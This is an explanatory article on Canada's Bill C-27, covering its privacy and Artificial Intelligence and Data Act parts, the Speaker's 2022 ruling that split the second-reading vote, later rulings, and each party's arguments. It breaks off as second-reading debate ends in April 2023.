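# Bill C-27 in the Canadian House of Commons, 2022–2023: second reading and the separate vote on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

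## What Bill C-27 contained and how second reading works

Bill C-27 was a Canadian government bill that combined a rewrite of the country's private-sector privacy law with its first proposed law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, the Liberal minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. Its short title, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, refers to ten principles for the digital economy that the government had published in 2019. Members debated the bill from November 2022 to April 2023 at second reading, when the House decides whether to accept a bill's principle. They then voted on the artificial intelligence part separately from the rest, as the Speaker had ruled they should. The bill went to committee and was still there when the session ended on 6 January 2025. The official record, the Parliament of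 Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), still lists it at that stage.

### Three acts in one bill

The bill had four parts. Each of the first three contained the full text of a new act, and the fourth dealt only with coming into force. The account of the parts here mostly follows *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), which the Library of Parliament published a month after the bill appeared.

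Part 1 would have enacted the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which governed how organisations collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of business. It would have replaced the privacy provisions of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), a 2000 law whose main principles are in a schedule and are not worded like an ordinary statute. Consent would have remained the default basis for handling someone's data, with new exceptions for certain business activities and for socially beneficial purposes. People would have gained the right to have their data erased and to receive an explanation when an automated system made a decision about them. The biggest change was in enforcement. The Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, could have ordered a company to stop a practice. Penalties could have reached $10 million or 3% of global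 revenue, whichever was higher, and a court could have fined an organisation up to $25 million or 5% for the most serious offences. The maximum fine under PIPEDA was $100,000.

Part 2 would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, with three to six members appointed by cabinet. The Commissioner could recommend a penalty under the new privacy act, but only the tribunal could impose one. The tribunal would also hear appeals from the Commissioner's findings and orders. It would have no other functions, so part 2 depended on part 1, and the two can naturally be grouped as the privacy parts.

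Part 3, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated international and interprovincial trade in AI systems. Its main duties fell on those responsible for "high-impact" systems, a category to be defined in later regulations. They would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output. The minister could have demanded records and ordered an organisation to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. According to the bill's summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), AIDA would also have prohibited possessing or using illegally obtained personal information to build or run an AI system, and making a system available if its use caused serious harm. Offences could have led to a fine or prison. The minister could have chosen an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to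 support the minister in enforcing the act, whereas the privacy parts of the bill relied on a commissioner independent of the government.

AIDA overlapped with the privacy parts of the bill. Its ban on illegally obtained data tied it to privacy law, and the right to an explanation of automated decisions brought AI into part 1. But AIDA applied well beyond personal information, which Champagne gave as the reason for having it. He said on 4 November that many people had urged the government to recognise the role of algorithms "even beyond their use of personal information", according to Hansard, the official report of debates (House of Commons, 2022).

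The privacy parts of the bill and AIDA also had different histories. The privacy parts were based on Bill C-11, which Champagne's predecessor, Navdeep Bains, introduced on 17 November 2020. C-11 contained earlier versions of both privacy acts, and it died without a second-reading vote when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021. (The English Hansard has Champagne referring to the time after the 2020 act "was passed", but it never passed.) C-11 drew detailed criticism, including a submission from the Privacy Commissioner's office to a House committee in May 2021, and the government revised the text before bringing it back. AIDA had no earlier version. When debate on C-27 opened, members had been able to study a draft of the privacy parts for nearly two years and the text of AIDA for less than five months.

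### What a vote at second reading decides

A government bill that starts in the House goes through a fixed series of steps there and a similar series in the Senate (Barnes, 2025, *The Legislative Process*). At first reading, the bill is introduced and printed, with no debate and no real vote. At second reading, members debate the principle of the bill. A committee then hears witnesses and studies the bill clause by clause, and the whole House can consider further amendments at report stage. At third reading, the House decides on the final text. Once both chambers have passed identical versions, the Governor General gives royal assent and the bill becomes law.

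The motion at second reading asks that the bill "be now read a second time" and that it go to a named committee. According to *Stages in the Legislative Process*, a chapter of the House of Commons' procedure manual, adopting the motion traditionally amounts to approving the bill's principle. The committee can then rewrite or delete clauses, but its amendments cannot contradict the principle the House has accepted.

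A yes vote at second reading does not oblige a member to vote for the bill again at third reading. Members of the House have disagreed about how much a yes vote does mean. In the older view, second reading was the most important stage. A special committee on procedure argued in 1968 that this was an exaggeration, and that a yes vote meant only that the House had given the bill preliminary consideration and wanted a committee to examine it. Both views survive in practice, and members who vote yes do not have to say which one applies to their vote. A no vote rejects the bill's principle, and if the noes win, the bill goes no further.

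Members have very few options at second reading besides voting yes or no. They cannot change the bill's text, and they can try to amend the motion in only three ways: by postponing the reading for three or six months, by declining to read the bill for a stated reason, or by withdrawing the bill and sending its subject matter to a committee. Adopting any of these ends the bill. A member who supports only half of a bill cannot use the second kind, called a reasoned amendment, to separate that half, because House practice rules out reasoned amendments that aim to divide the bill or merely object to portions of it.

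So under the ordinary rules, a member who wanted the privacy parts without AIDA had a single vote covering both. Later, a committee could vote down individual clauses, and the House of Commons' *Legislative Process* notes that members may move to delete a clause at report stage. But by then the House would already have approved the principle of the whole bill. The government could have avoided this by sending C-27 to committee before second reading, which leaves the principle open to change, but Champagne took the usual route.

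### The numbers in a minority House

The general election of September 2021 elected 160 Liberals, 119 Conservatives, 32 members of the Bloc Québécois (which runs candidates only in Quebec), 25 New Democrats (NDP) and 2 Greens. A majority of the 338 seats is 170, so Justin Trudeau's Liberals governed as a minority, ten seats short. Departures and vacancies changed these figures by a few seats before the votes on C-27, but the Liberals still lacked a majority.

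To pass a bill, the Liberals needed the support of any one of the three larger opposition parties. They had 185 votes with the NDP and 192 with the Bloc. The Conservatives and the Bloc together held 151 seats, fewer than the Liberals alone, so they could normally defeat a bill only if the NDP joined them. In March 2022 the NDP agreed to support the government on budgets and on confidence votes, the votes that can bring a government down. The NDP remained free to vote as it liked on ordinary bills such as C-27.

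On the morning that debate on C-27 opened, the House passed a tax motion by 207 votes to 109, which shows how other parties could join the Liberals to form a majority. Only Conservatives voted against the motion. Bloc leader Yves-François Blanchet, the NDP's Peter Julian and Green member Elizabeth May all voted with the Liberals.

### Standing Order 69.1

In Canada, a bill that bundles several measures is called an omnibus bill, and members have complained for decades that they cannot express two opinions with one vote on such a bill. Until 2017 the Speaker could do little about this. Speakers had long been able to divide a complicated motion. In the flag debate of 1964, for example, Speaker Alan Macnaughton separated the question of a new Canadian flag from the question of continuing to use the Union Jack. But this power did not extend to bills. When a member asked the Speaker to divide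 an energy bill in 1982, she found that she had no authority to do so, according to the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Jeanne Sauvé 1980-1984*.

The Liberals came to office in 2015 promising to deal with omnibus bills. Bardish Chagger, the government House leader, defended the rule changes by pointing to an "abuse of omnibus legislation" under the previous Conservative government (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #197 of the 42nd Parliament, 1st session*). The House adopted Standing Order 69.1 on 20 June 2017, and it took effect that September, according to a ruling in the House of Commons' *The Legislative Process / Form of Bills*.

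The rule applies to government bills that would repeal, amend or enact more than one act, and C-27 would have enacted three. The Speaker may divide the question where there is no "common element connecting the various provisions", or where the bill links unrelated matters. The test's weak point is that the current Standing Orders (House of Commons, 2025) set no limit on how general a common element may be. Almost any two measures have something in common if described broadly enough, so the outcome depends heavily on the Speaker's judgement. In the first ruling under the rule, in November 2017, Speaker Geoff Regan asked whether the matters were "so unrelated as to warrant a separate vote".

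That ruling, in the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015–2019*, also explains how a request should work. A member raises a point of order, preferably early, and suggests which clauses belong together. If the member waits too long, the Speaker may have to put the bill to a single vote. If the Speaker agrees, the House votes on each thematic group of clauses.

The power covers only the motions for second and third reading. It does not extend to a motion to send a bill to committee before second reading, according to another ruling in *The Legislative Process / Form of Bills*. It also does not add debate, since the rule requires "a single debate at each stage". A member with ten minutes to speak on C-27 therefore had ten minutes for privacy and artificial intelligence together, however many votes followed.

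The rule does not apply to a bill whose main purpose is to implement a budget, provided that the bill contains only measures the government announced in the budget or its accompanying documents. Regan ruled in November 2017 that if a budget bill also contains unannounced measures, only those measures get their own votes, and the rest of the bill stays together. That ruling is also in the *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan*.

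### Dividing the question and dividing the bill

Standing Order 69.1 lets the Speaker divide the question for voting, but not the bill itself.

Suppose a government bill would license beekeepers in part 1 and set safety rules for ferries in part 2. In a chamber of 100 members, 60 favour the first part and 45 the second. If the Speaker divides the question, the House holds one debate and two votes. Part 1 carries and part 2 fails, so the ferry rules drop out of the bill, the Speaker orders a reprint, and the committee receives a bill containing only part 1. If both parts carry, they go to the same committee as one bill, and a long dispute there over ferries delays the beekeeping part as well. If the House had divided the bill instead, there would be two bills from that point on, and the beekeeping bill could become law while the ferry bill was still in committee.

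A bill can be divided only if the House adopts a motion to divide it or gives the committee an instruction, which is a motion granting a committee a power it would otherwise lack. Members cannot attach an instruction to the second-reading motion as an amendment. They have to wait until the House has sent the bill to committee and, usually, give 48 hours' notice. The instruction permits the committee to divide the bill but does not require it to. In the House of 2022, the three larger opposition parties together had enough votes to adopt an instruction. Timing was a harder problem, because if the sitting ends before debate on such a motion does, the government decides when the debate resumes.

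The Senate has no equivalent of Standing Order 69.1. In June 2025, a senator asked for separate votes on parts of Bill C-5, as the House had just held, but the Senate's Speaker refused. The Speaker reasoned in *One Canadian Economy Bill* (Senate of Canada, 2025) that rejecting one portion of a bill would be equivalent to amending it, which Senate procedure does not allow at second reading. Senators who object to a portion can move to amend the text at third reading. If C-27 had reached the Senate with AIDA still in it, senators would have voted once on the whole bill at second reading.

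## The Speaker's ruling of November 2022

On 22 November 2022, eighteen days after second-reading debate began, Peter Julian, the NDP's House leader, asked for a separate vote on AIDA. He said AI must be regulated but objected to the government doing it inside a privacy bill. The Conservatives supported him the same day, the government replied on 23 November, and Speaker Anthony Rota ruled on 28 November.

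Whether AIDA received a separate vote affected how the Conservatives would treat the whole bill. Rick Perkins, a Conservative from Nova Scotia, said on 28 November that without a separate vote on AIDA the bill needed to be defeated (openparliament.ca, 2022). He also thought the privacy parts did too little to protect individuals, so he might have opposed them even with a separate vote.

### The arguments

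Julian made two comparisons, which openparliament.ca reproduces from Hansard. He noted that parts 1 and 2 had been the core of the old Bill C-11, which had not included AIDA. This is weak evidence by itself, since a government can add a closely related measure when it brings a bill back. His comparison of the purpose clauses was stronger. Part 1 was meant to protect personal information while letting organisations use it for reasonable purposes. AIDA was meant to regulate trade in AI systems, through common requirements for their design, development and use, and to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm. Its purpose clause did not mention privacy or personal information.

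Julian accepted that parts 1 and 2 belonged together. But his claim that they had "nothing in common" with AIDA was overstated, because they overlapped with it on automated decisions and illegally obtained data.

Andrew Scheer, the Conservative House leader, added a more technical argument about cross-references. Earlier Speakers had kept parts of a bill together when each part referred repeatedly to the other. Scheer said AIDA never referred to the tribunal act and referred to the new privacy act only once, to borrow its definition of "personal information". He also asked Rota to read Standing Order 69.1 generously. In his account, also on openparliament.ca, the House had adopted the rule so that members could show constituents which parts of a bill they supported. He warned that powers given to the Speaker tend to become more rigid as precedents build up, so a strict reading this early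 could limit the rule for years.

Perkins said in a speech that AIDA gave the minister the power to regulate, investigate and penalise, and had no connection to the Privacy Commissioner or the new tribunal (openparliament.ca, 2022).

Kevin Lamoureux, parliamentary secretary to the government House leader, replied that the protection of privacy linked all three parts of the bill. He said Canadians consulted about the earlier privacy bill had worried about AI systems using their information and about biased results. Part 1's rules on automated decisions addressed some of these concerns, but privacy law could not address them all, and the government had written AIDA to cover the wider effects of AI systems from design to deployment. He said members who considered the privacy parts without AIDA would have an "incomplete picture" (openparliament.ca, 2022).

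Lamoureux's reply explains why a government might want both laws, but it is less convincing as a case for a single vote, since the debate would cover all three parts either way. Lamoureux also conceded that AIDA went beyond privacy when he described it as covering systems that process personal information "and other data about human activities". Champagne had said much the same when he opened the debate.

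### The precedent from 2018

Lamoureux had made a similar argument in 2018 about Bill C-69, and Speaker Geoff Regan had rejected it. That bill created an impact assessment act in part 1 and an energy regulator act in part 2, and changed the law on navigable waters in part 3. NDP member Ruth Ellen Brosseau wanted a vote on each part, and Lamoureux answered that the parts all belonged to one environmental initiative.

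In his ruling of 1 March 2018, published among the House of Commons' procedural decisions, Regan agreed that the whole bill concerned environmental protection. He then considered whether Standing Order 69.1 covered only obviously unrelated matters or also let members take a position on specific initiatives within a mixed bill. He chose the broader interpretation.

To support it, he cited the procedure manual of Quebec's National Assembly, which warns against confusing a bill's principles with the field it concerns. Nearly every bill belongs to some field, so if a shared field were enough to require a single vote, the Speaker could hardly ever divide the question. Regan concluded that he could allow separate votes within one policy area if the initiatives were "sufficiently distinct to warrant a separate decision of the House".

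Brosseau got two votes instead of three. Regan kept parts 1 and 2 together because each depended on the other. For example, the impact assessment act had special provisions for projects that the energy regulator oversaw. He separated part 3, on navigation, even though part 2 contained some references to it. He thought those references did not link the parts closely enough to require a single vote, and that members could correct them later if the House rejected part 3.

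### What Rota decided

About half of Rota's short ruling, as published on openparliament.ca, summarises what the members had said. He then explained that he could divide the question for voting but could not divide the bill for study. He agreed with Lamoureux that a "broad theme", the use and protection of personal information, connected the three parts. But he found that only parts 1 and 2 were closely related, relying on Scheer's point that AIDA and the rest of the bill shared a definition of "personal information" but had no other cross-references. Finally, he quoted Regan's question about the purpose of the rule and said that, without a clear link beyond the privacy theme, he was willing to divide the question.

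He ordered two votes at second reading, the first on parts 1 and 2, including the schedule to the new privacy act, and the second on AIDA. If the House rejected any part, he would have the bill reprinted for the committee without it. He did not say which vote would cover part 4, on coming into force. Deputy Speaker Bruce Stanton had assigned such clauses to the different votes when he divided the question on a national security bill in June 2018.

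The ruling is hard to reconcile with the wording of Standing Order 69.1, which applies when a bill lacks a common element or links unrelated matters. Rota found something in common and still divided the question. On a literal reading, Lamoureux's theme might have been enough to keep a single vote. Rota instead asked whether the matters were "closely related", a test that makes it easier for a member to get a separate vote. He took that test from Regan's ruling but quoted only Regan's question. He left out the answer and the passage on field and principle that Julian had relied on, so anyone reading the 2022 ruling alone has to infer the answer from the result.

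Rota's reading is still the more sensible one, for the reason Regan gave in 2018. But it requires the Speaker to judge how closely a bill's parts must be connected, and Rota based that judgment almost entirely on cross-references.

### Are cross-references a good test?

Cross-references are attractive evidence for a Speaker because anyone can count them, while members can disagree about whether a theme unites a bill. They also help show whether one part could work without the other. The privacy parts did not refer to AIDA, so they would have needed no changes if the House had rejected it. If the House had kept AIDA and rejected the privacy parts, one definition would have had to be rewritten.

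The government's case illustrates how two acts can be related without referring to each other. If a bank used an AI system to decide who gets a loan, a rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation under part 1. Under AIDA, if the regulations treated the system as high-impact, those responsible for it would have had to look for biased results and reduce the risk of them. Because both acts would have applied to the same system, a member worried about unfair lending could reasonably have seen them as two halves of one policy.

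The number of references also does not show how much each one matters. The single reference that Scheer called "tiny" gave AIDA its definition of personal information, which determined how far the ban on illegally obtained data reached. Bill C-69 amended more than 30 other acts, but mostly to update the names of agencies and statutes, and Regan gave that number little weight. If Speakers simply counted references, a government could avoid separate votes by writing extra ones into a bill.

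Looking at what the references do is more useful, and Stanton's ruling on the 2018 national security bill, also published by the House of Commons, is a good example. Matthew Dubé, another NDP member, had asked for six votes, and Stanton allowed three. He kept the first four parts together because some of them created bodies that had duties under others. For instance, a new review agency would oversee the Communications Security Establishment, whose powers were in a different part. Stanton gave the air travel "no-fly list" its own vote.

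By this measure, AIDA was clearly separate. As Perkins had pointed out, the Privacy Commissioner and the tribunal had no part in enforcing it. Rota left this point out when he summarised Perkins's speech, and kept only the claim that privacy had nothing to do with regulating AI. The enforcement point would have supported his conclusion better. It would also have answered Lamoureux more directly, since two laws can apply to the same bank and still be separate choices. A member could want the right to an explanation but oppose giving a minister the powers in AIDA.

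### A separate vote without separate study

Elizabeth May of the Green Party did not think the ruling was "good enough". She doubted that the committee could set aside witnesses and concentrate on the AI part, and she wanted enough time to understand and amend it (openparliament.ca). On the day of the ruling, Brian Masse of the NDP similarly complained that members were "stuck with" a separate vote and could not send the parts to different committees (openparliament.ca, 2022).

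Speaker Rota said that the objective was "not to divide the bill for consideration purposes", but to let the House decide separately on questions that were not closely related. Julian had gone further, arguing that separate votes would help members study the bill thoroughly, but the rule gave Rota no power to order separate study.

Masse then said, wrongly, that only the government could split the bill. The House could have given the committee an instruction allowing it to do so, and Masse himself moved one in December 2024 (openparliament.ca, 2024). In March 2023, May was still asking whether the Conservatives would support a split (openparliament.ca, 2023). The next month, the House sent the whole bill to the industry committee.

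### Later rulings

Rota's successor, Greg Fergus, cited the C-27 ruling on 30 January 2024 when he ruled on Bill C-59, which implemented parts of a budget and an autumn economic statement. The Conservatives wanted to divide the bill into 16 pieces, while the government said that measures to make life more affordable belonged together. Fergus found that some measures came from neither the budget nor the statement, so the exception for budget bills did not apply, and he ordered nine votes.

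Fergus quoted Rota's sentence about the purpose of the rule, with its date and page, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #271 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. He gave cross-references less emphasis than Rota had, saying they "may also be an indicator" and listing a shared objective as another. He also said that a broad common theme was not enough, but he applied this unevenly. He put 219 of the bill's 365 clauses into a single vote because they all came from the 2023 budget, a theme no narrower than privacy.

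The C-59 case also suggests that AIDA would probably have had its own vote again if C-27 had reached third reading. Rota had ordered separate votes only at second reading. But when C-59 came up for its final vote in May 2024, the Chair recalled a 2017 statement by Regan that third-reading votes would follow a similar pattern, according to openparliament.ca.

The next case came on 20 June 2025, with Bill C-5. Part 1 removed federal barriers to trade and labour mobility within Canada, and part 2 set up a faster approval process for major projects considered to be in the national interest. The House had passed the bill at second reading on 16 June in a single vote, by 304 to 29, according to myparliament.ca's *Vote details* (2025). Jenny Kwan, an NDP member, asked for separate votes on the morning of third reading. She quoted the same passages from Regan that Julian had used, according to openparliament.ca's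 *House of Commons Hansard #20 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*.

The Speaker was absent, so Deputy Speaker Tom Kmiec made the decision, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 20* (2025). Kmiec, the member for Calgary Shepard, had been the first to bring the Quebec distinction to Regan's attention in 2017. He criticised Kwan for waiting so long and considered her request only because the bill was simple to analyse. He found that both parts were meant to strengthen the economy, but that each could achieve its purpose without the other and there were no cross-references between them, so he ordered two votes. The ruling, on openparliament.ca, cites Regan's first decision from 2017 and does not mention C-27.

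Part 1 passed by 335 to 1, according to myparliament.ca, and part 2 by 306 to 31, according to openparliament.ca. The Liberals and Conservatives supported part 2, while the Bloc, the NDP and May opposed it. Most of those opponents must have voted for part 1, since only one member voted against it. Both parts would have passed without Kwan's request, but a single vote, like the one four days earlier, would not have shown that the opposition was almost entirely to the major projects.

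On 1 June 2026 the Speaker ruled on Bill C-31, a budget bill that included a new system for handling air travel complaints. The member for Mirabel wanted a separate vote on that system and wanted the transport committee to study it. The government pointed to passages in the 2025 budget about airports and about fines, but the Speaker found that the new system went well beyond them. The government had announced the details later, in an economic update, which did not count as a budget presentation under the exception. The system was also a distinct proposal, so it got its own vote.

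The Speaker refused to send it to the transport committee because the rule covers only voting. Whatever the House adopted would go to the finance committee unless the House decided otherwise. The ruling, available on openparliament.ca, relies on Fergus's decision of January 2024 and does not cite Rota's.

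## What each party argued at second reading

The House debated Bill C-27 on 4 and 28 November 2022, 7 and 28 March 2023, and 20 April 2023. The Parliament of Canada also lists 24 April, the day of the votes.

Members of every party agreed that the privacy law from 2000 needed replacing. The three larger opposition parties made many of the same complaints about the privacy parts of the bill, and all three thought AIDA should have been a separate bill. They disagreed mainly about whether a committee could fix the bill. The Bloc and the NDP thought it could, while the Conservatives gave several different answers.

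### The Liberals

Champagne opened the debate on 4 November by speaking mostly about privacy, especially children's privacy. The bill would treat minors' information as sensitive, so companies would have to protect it more carefully. He called sending the bill to committee the best Christmas gift members could give children. According to openparliament.ca, he also said small and medium-sized businesses needed the new law to keep sharing information with European partners. The European Union allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate. Canada had held that status since 2001, and the EU was reviewing it.

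On 28 November Ya'ara Saks, a parliamentary secretary, also argued that companies could face different rules in each province if the federal government did nothing. Quebec had already amended its privacy law, and British Columbia, Alberta and Ontario were considering changes.

Champagne proposed that AIDA prohibit the worst conduct immediately and leave most of the detail to regulations. He said the law was "designed in a way that it can grow and evolve over time" and that the government would work with industry and civil society on rules for how companies should assess and reduce risks. Chandra Arya, another Liberal, defended this approach on 7 March, saying that AI was changing almost daily and that a definition written into the act would be hard to update. Lamoureux agreed, and had already said that some of what the opposition found missing from the bill might be "best done in regulation".

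Brad Redekopp, a Conservative from Saskatoon, asked why the government had not presented these regulations with the bill. Lamoureux replied that members would get a better sense of them in committee, but he also said there was no pile of regulations ready to go (House of Commons Hansard, 7 March). A committee could therefore ask officials about their plans but could not study the regulations themselves.

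Lamoureux argued more broadly that committee was the right place to settle disagreements about the bill. He said that time in the House was limited, while a committee could question officials and hear from experts, and that the government would accept amendments that improved the bill. When the Conservative Ziad Aboultaif listed changes he wanted, Lamoureux pointed out that Aboultaif could never propose them if the bill failed at second reading. Aboultaif answered that it was up to the government to make its bill acceptable.

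One exchange on 28 November supports Lamoureux's view. Rick Perkins had complained that the bill was meant to protect minors but did not define the term. Officials had told him that the definition would depend on provincial law, so a company could face a different age limit in each province. Mark Gerretsen, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, admitted that he had assumed "minor" meant anyone under 18. He said Perkins had made him think again and that the committee should look at the definition, according to the House of Commons' *Commons Debates* (2022).

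The government's timetable kept slipping. In November, Lamoureux hoped the bill would pass second reading by the end of the year. In March, he hoped it would complete its passage before summer, then conceded this might be optimistic.

### The Conservatives

Ryan Williams, an Ontario member, gave the first Conservative response on 4 November. His main objection to the privacy parts was that they did not recognise privacy as a fundamental right. Without that recognition, he argued, a court or tribunal would weigh a person's privacy against a company's commercial interests as if the two were equal. Champagne answered that the bill's preamble recognised privacy rights. Perkins replied on 28 November that a preamble has little legal effect, and that the recognition also had to be in clause 5, which set out the act's purpose. He said officials had told him that putting it there would intrude on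 provincial jurisdiction, and that neither he nor the Privacy Commissioner agreed.

The Conservatives' second objection was to the "legitimate interest" exception in clause 18, which would have let an organisation use personal information without the person's knowledge or consent if its interest outweighed any adverse effect on that person. Williams objected that companies would decide for themselves what counted as a legitimate interest. He also compared the clause with a similar exception in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires a company to weigh its interest against the person's interests and fundamental freedoms. Under Bill C-27, the company would have had to weigh its interest only against adverse effects, and Williams noted that some courts had not treated the ordinary stress of a data breach as a harm deserving compensation. His speech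 is in the House of Commons Hansard for 4 November.

Liberal MP Brenda Shanahan replied, reasonably, that a company photographing streets for a digital map could not get consent from every resident. Andy Fillmore, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, added that a company relying on the exception would have to assess the effects on individuals and reduce them, and that the Privacy Commissioner could ask to see the assessment. These conditions made the exception narrower than the Conservatives suggested, but the company would still make the first judgement, and the people affected might never learn of it.

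Perkins also criticized the clause as too strict. It barred companies from using the exception to influence someone's behaviour, and he said this could make Netflix and Spotify recommendations illegal. He seems to have misread the clause. By Fillmore's description, the limit applied only to companies relying on the exception, so a service could still make recommendations to customers who had consented.

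The third complaint was about the tribunal. Williams said a ruling from the Privacy Commissioner already took about a year on average, and that the tribunal and a further appeal could each add another year. Someone with limited means might spend three years fighting Facebook or Amazon. He wanted the Commissioner to impose fines directly, and said the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand managed without such a tribunal.

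Champagne defended the tribunal as a check on a more powerful commissioner, and said its decisions could be appealed to the Federal Court of Appeal. But Cathay Wagantall, a Saskatchewan Conservative, said on 28 November that the decisions would be final except for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful or reasonable rather than deciding the case again. She also objected that only half of the tribunal's members would need experience in privacy law.

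On AIDA, the Conservatives mostly objected to how much the bill left to the government. Perkins complained that the bill did not define the "high-impact" systems it would regulate. In March he said the minister would be "judge, jury and executioner", which was an exaggeration, since the bill left the criteria for high-impact systems to cabinet and only a court could convict anyone of an offence. His objection that Parliament would not vote on the regulations was better founded. Dan Albas, a British Columbia Conservative, objected that the government would exempt itself while holding companies responsible for "serious harm", a term he said the bill did not define. Williams and Wagantall said that consultation had begun only in June 2022, the month the government introduced the bill.

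The Conservatives were less clear about what to do next. Wagantall said on 28 November that if the government split the bill, the party would work on improving it in committee. The same afternoon James Bezan, from Manitoba, said he would vote against the bill, and suggested that the House could defeat it and make the government consult again. On 7 March Lamoureux said he understood that the Conservatives were supporting the bill. Perkins corrected him, saying "We are opposing the bill". Within half an hour, Redekopp recommended committee study and Aboultaif promised amendments there.

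By 20 April there were at least three Conservative positions. Michelle Rempel Garner, from Calgary, wanted AIDA shelved. Michael Cooper, also from Alberta, wanted the House to defeat the whole bill. Cheryl Gallant, from Ontario, wanted to split it and send the privacy bill to committee. Cooper and Gallant differed mainly over the privacy parts, which she thought worth studying. The Speaker's ruling let members vote separately on those parts and AIDA even if the government refused to split the bill.

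### The Bloc Québécois

René Villemure, the Bloc member for Trois-Rivières, said on 4 November that his party would support the bill at second reading and expected the real work to happen in committee. His main concern about the privacy parts was Quebec's privacy law, Law 25. He said that under the earlier Bill C-11, a Quebec company would have had to follow both Quebec and federal law as soon as its data left the province, even where the two conflicted.

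Bill C-27 would have let cabinet exempt organisations covered by a "substantially similar" provincial law. When Villemure asked, the minister's office told him that a Quebec business would be exempt for all its activities, even if the information left Quebec. He was less sure about companies elsewhere that collected information from Quebecers. Quebec's law protected people according to where they lived, whereas the federal bill relied on Parliament's power over trade.

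On 28 November, Julie Vignola of the Bloc Québécois pointed out that the bill did not guarantee an exemption. She asked the Liberal Francesco Sorbara whether he would work to secure a cabinet order for Quebec. He said Ottawa would defer to similar provincial laws, but he did not commit to an order. The exemption was also in the new privacy act and covered only personal information, so it would not have exempted a Quebec company from AIDA.

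Villemure called AIDA "more of a draft than a law". He said it had an enforcement system but very few requirements, and relied too much on the industry's good faith. He wanted the government to come back with a better version, as it had with Bill C-11. But withdrawing all of C-27 would delay the privacy reforms while the EU was reviewing Canada's law. He therefore suggested splitting the bill so the privacy parts could go ahead while the government reworked AIDA.

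This was close to what Gallant wanted in April, but the Bloc did not make its support depend on it. Marie-Hélène Gaudreau also raised the problem on 28 November, telling Shanahan that the bill was "really two bills in one". Shanahan replied about banks and data breaches. Luc Desilets, also of the Bloc, had a better opinion of AIDA than Villemure did, calling it "an important step forward". He saw in it the beginnings of an interesting legal framework.

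An AI system can sometimes work out who a person is by combining several sets of anonymous data. Villemure also said that neither the bill's privacy rules nor AIDA dealt with this, because the company would not have collected any personal information.

### The NDP and the Greens

Brian Masse said on 28 November that the NDP would agree to send the bill to committee. He thought the privacy parts favoured business and gave people even less control over their data than Bill C-11 would have. He also wanted better compensation for victims of data breaches. After a breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, a US settlement of up to $700 million included $425 million for consumers. His colleague Lisa Marie Barron said that in Canada, Equifax had signed a compliance agreement with no fine and no compensation. Alexandre Boulerice, an NDP member from Montreal, argued in March that the bill would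 not fix this because the new right to sue came with too many conditions.

Matthew Green, the NDP member for Hamilton Centre, confirmed on 7 March that the party would vote for the bill at second reading, but he expected to need "a long list of amendments". For example, he wanted rules for data brokers, which trade in personal information, and a right to challenge an automated decision before a human. He drew partly on a report by the Centre for Digital Rights that called the bill "Not Fit For Purpose".

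NDP members differed on the privacy tribunal. Green cited the Privacy Commissioner's office, which thought the tribunal was unnecessary and likely to slow cases down. Boulerice, who shared Green's speaking time, welcomed the tribunal but said the bill did not go far enough.

On AIDA, Masse was glad that the government had brought AI before Parliament, but said it needed much more debate than the privacy parts. Green called for an AI commissioner independent of the government, and for an independent tribunal to impose penalties. He did not want the tribunal proposed in the privacy parts, but AIDA, unlike those parts, had no independent regulator. He also wanted the act to cover government institutions, much as Albas, a Conservative, had argued.

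Boulerice worried about haste. People working in his riding's growing AI industry had told him that Canada's rules should be compatible with those of its trading partners, or it would be harder to attract talent.

The Greens also supported sending the bill to committee, with reservations. Elizabeth May said on 28 November that she would vote for it and propose amendments. She largely agreed with the digital-rights group OpenMedia, which had given the privacy parts a D. She and Mike Morrice wanted privacy law to cover federal political parties, which the bill left out. May's concern about AIDA was the lack of separate study.

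### How ChatGPT changed the debate

On 30 November 2022, two days after the Speaker's ruling, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that was free to try and could answer questions and write text on almost any subject. Until then, members had mostly discussed AI as something that companies and police used on people. In the debate of 28 November, Gerretsen talked about targeted advertising and film recommendations. Bezan talked about Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial-recognition database from social media images. The RCMP, the federal police, had used the database.

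On 7 March, members still debated for more than an hour and a half without mentioning ChatGPT. Several brought up Clearview again, along with a Tim Hortons app that had tracked customers' movements. Redekopp's main example of AI was Chinook, software that the immigration department used to process applications in bulk.

In November, AIDA's critics had called the act vague and rushed. By 20 April, they could also argue that it was already obsolete, because the government had written it before ChatGPT appeared. Supporters replied that delay would leave AI unregulated while it spread. Gerretsen had made a similar point in November, saying that rules were needed so that the government would not have to "play catch-up even more later on".

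The claim that AIDA was obsolete was only partly right. The bill's definition of an AI system included software that generates content, so being new did not exclude ChatGPT. Cabinet could also have added chatbots to the high-impact category by regulation, the kind of flexibility Champagne had wanted. The bill was less clear about how that category would work for a chatbot. A regulator can judge the risk of a bank's lending system by its one main use, but people can ask the same chatbot for a recipe or for medical advice. The bill did not specify whether regulators should judge a chatbot by its most dangerous use or its most common one.

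The argument against delay was weaker than it sounded. Passing AIDA would have created some criminal offences, but the duties for high-impact systems could not take effect until cabinet had defined the category, and no regulations were ready. In the meantime, existing privacy law covered some AI uses. The Privacy Commissioner had found that Clearview broke that law, although he had no power to fine the company. Shelving AIDA would still have delayed the regulations, since cabinet cannot make regulations under an act that Parliament has not passed.

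## The two votes of April 2023 and the referral to committee

Second-reading debate on Bill C-27 ended on Thursday 20 April 2023. The House had started that day with a Bloc motion about the aerospace industry and returned to C-27 only after question period. Just before the debate resumed, government House leader Mark Holland announced the following week's business. According to the House of Commons Hansard, he scheduled three days for the budget bill and none for C-27, so the government apparently expected the debate to finish that afternoon.

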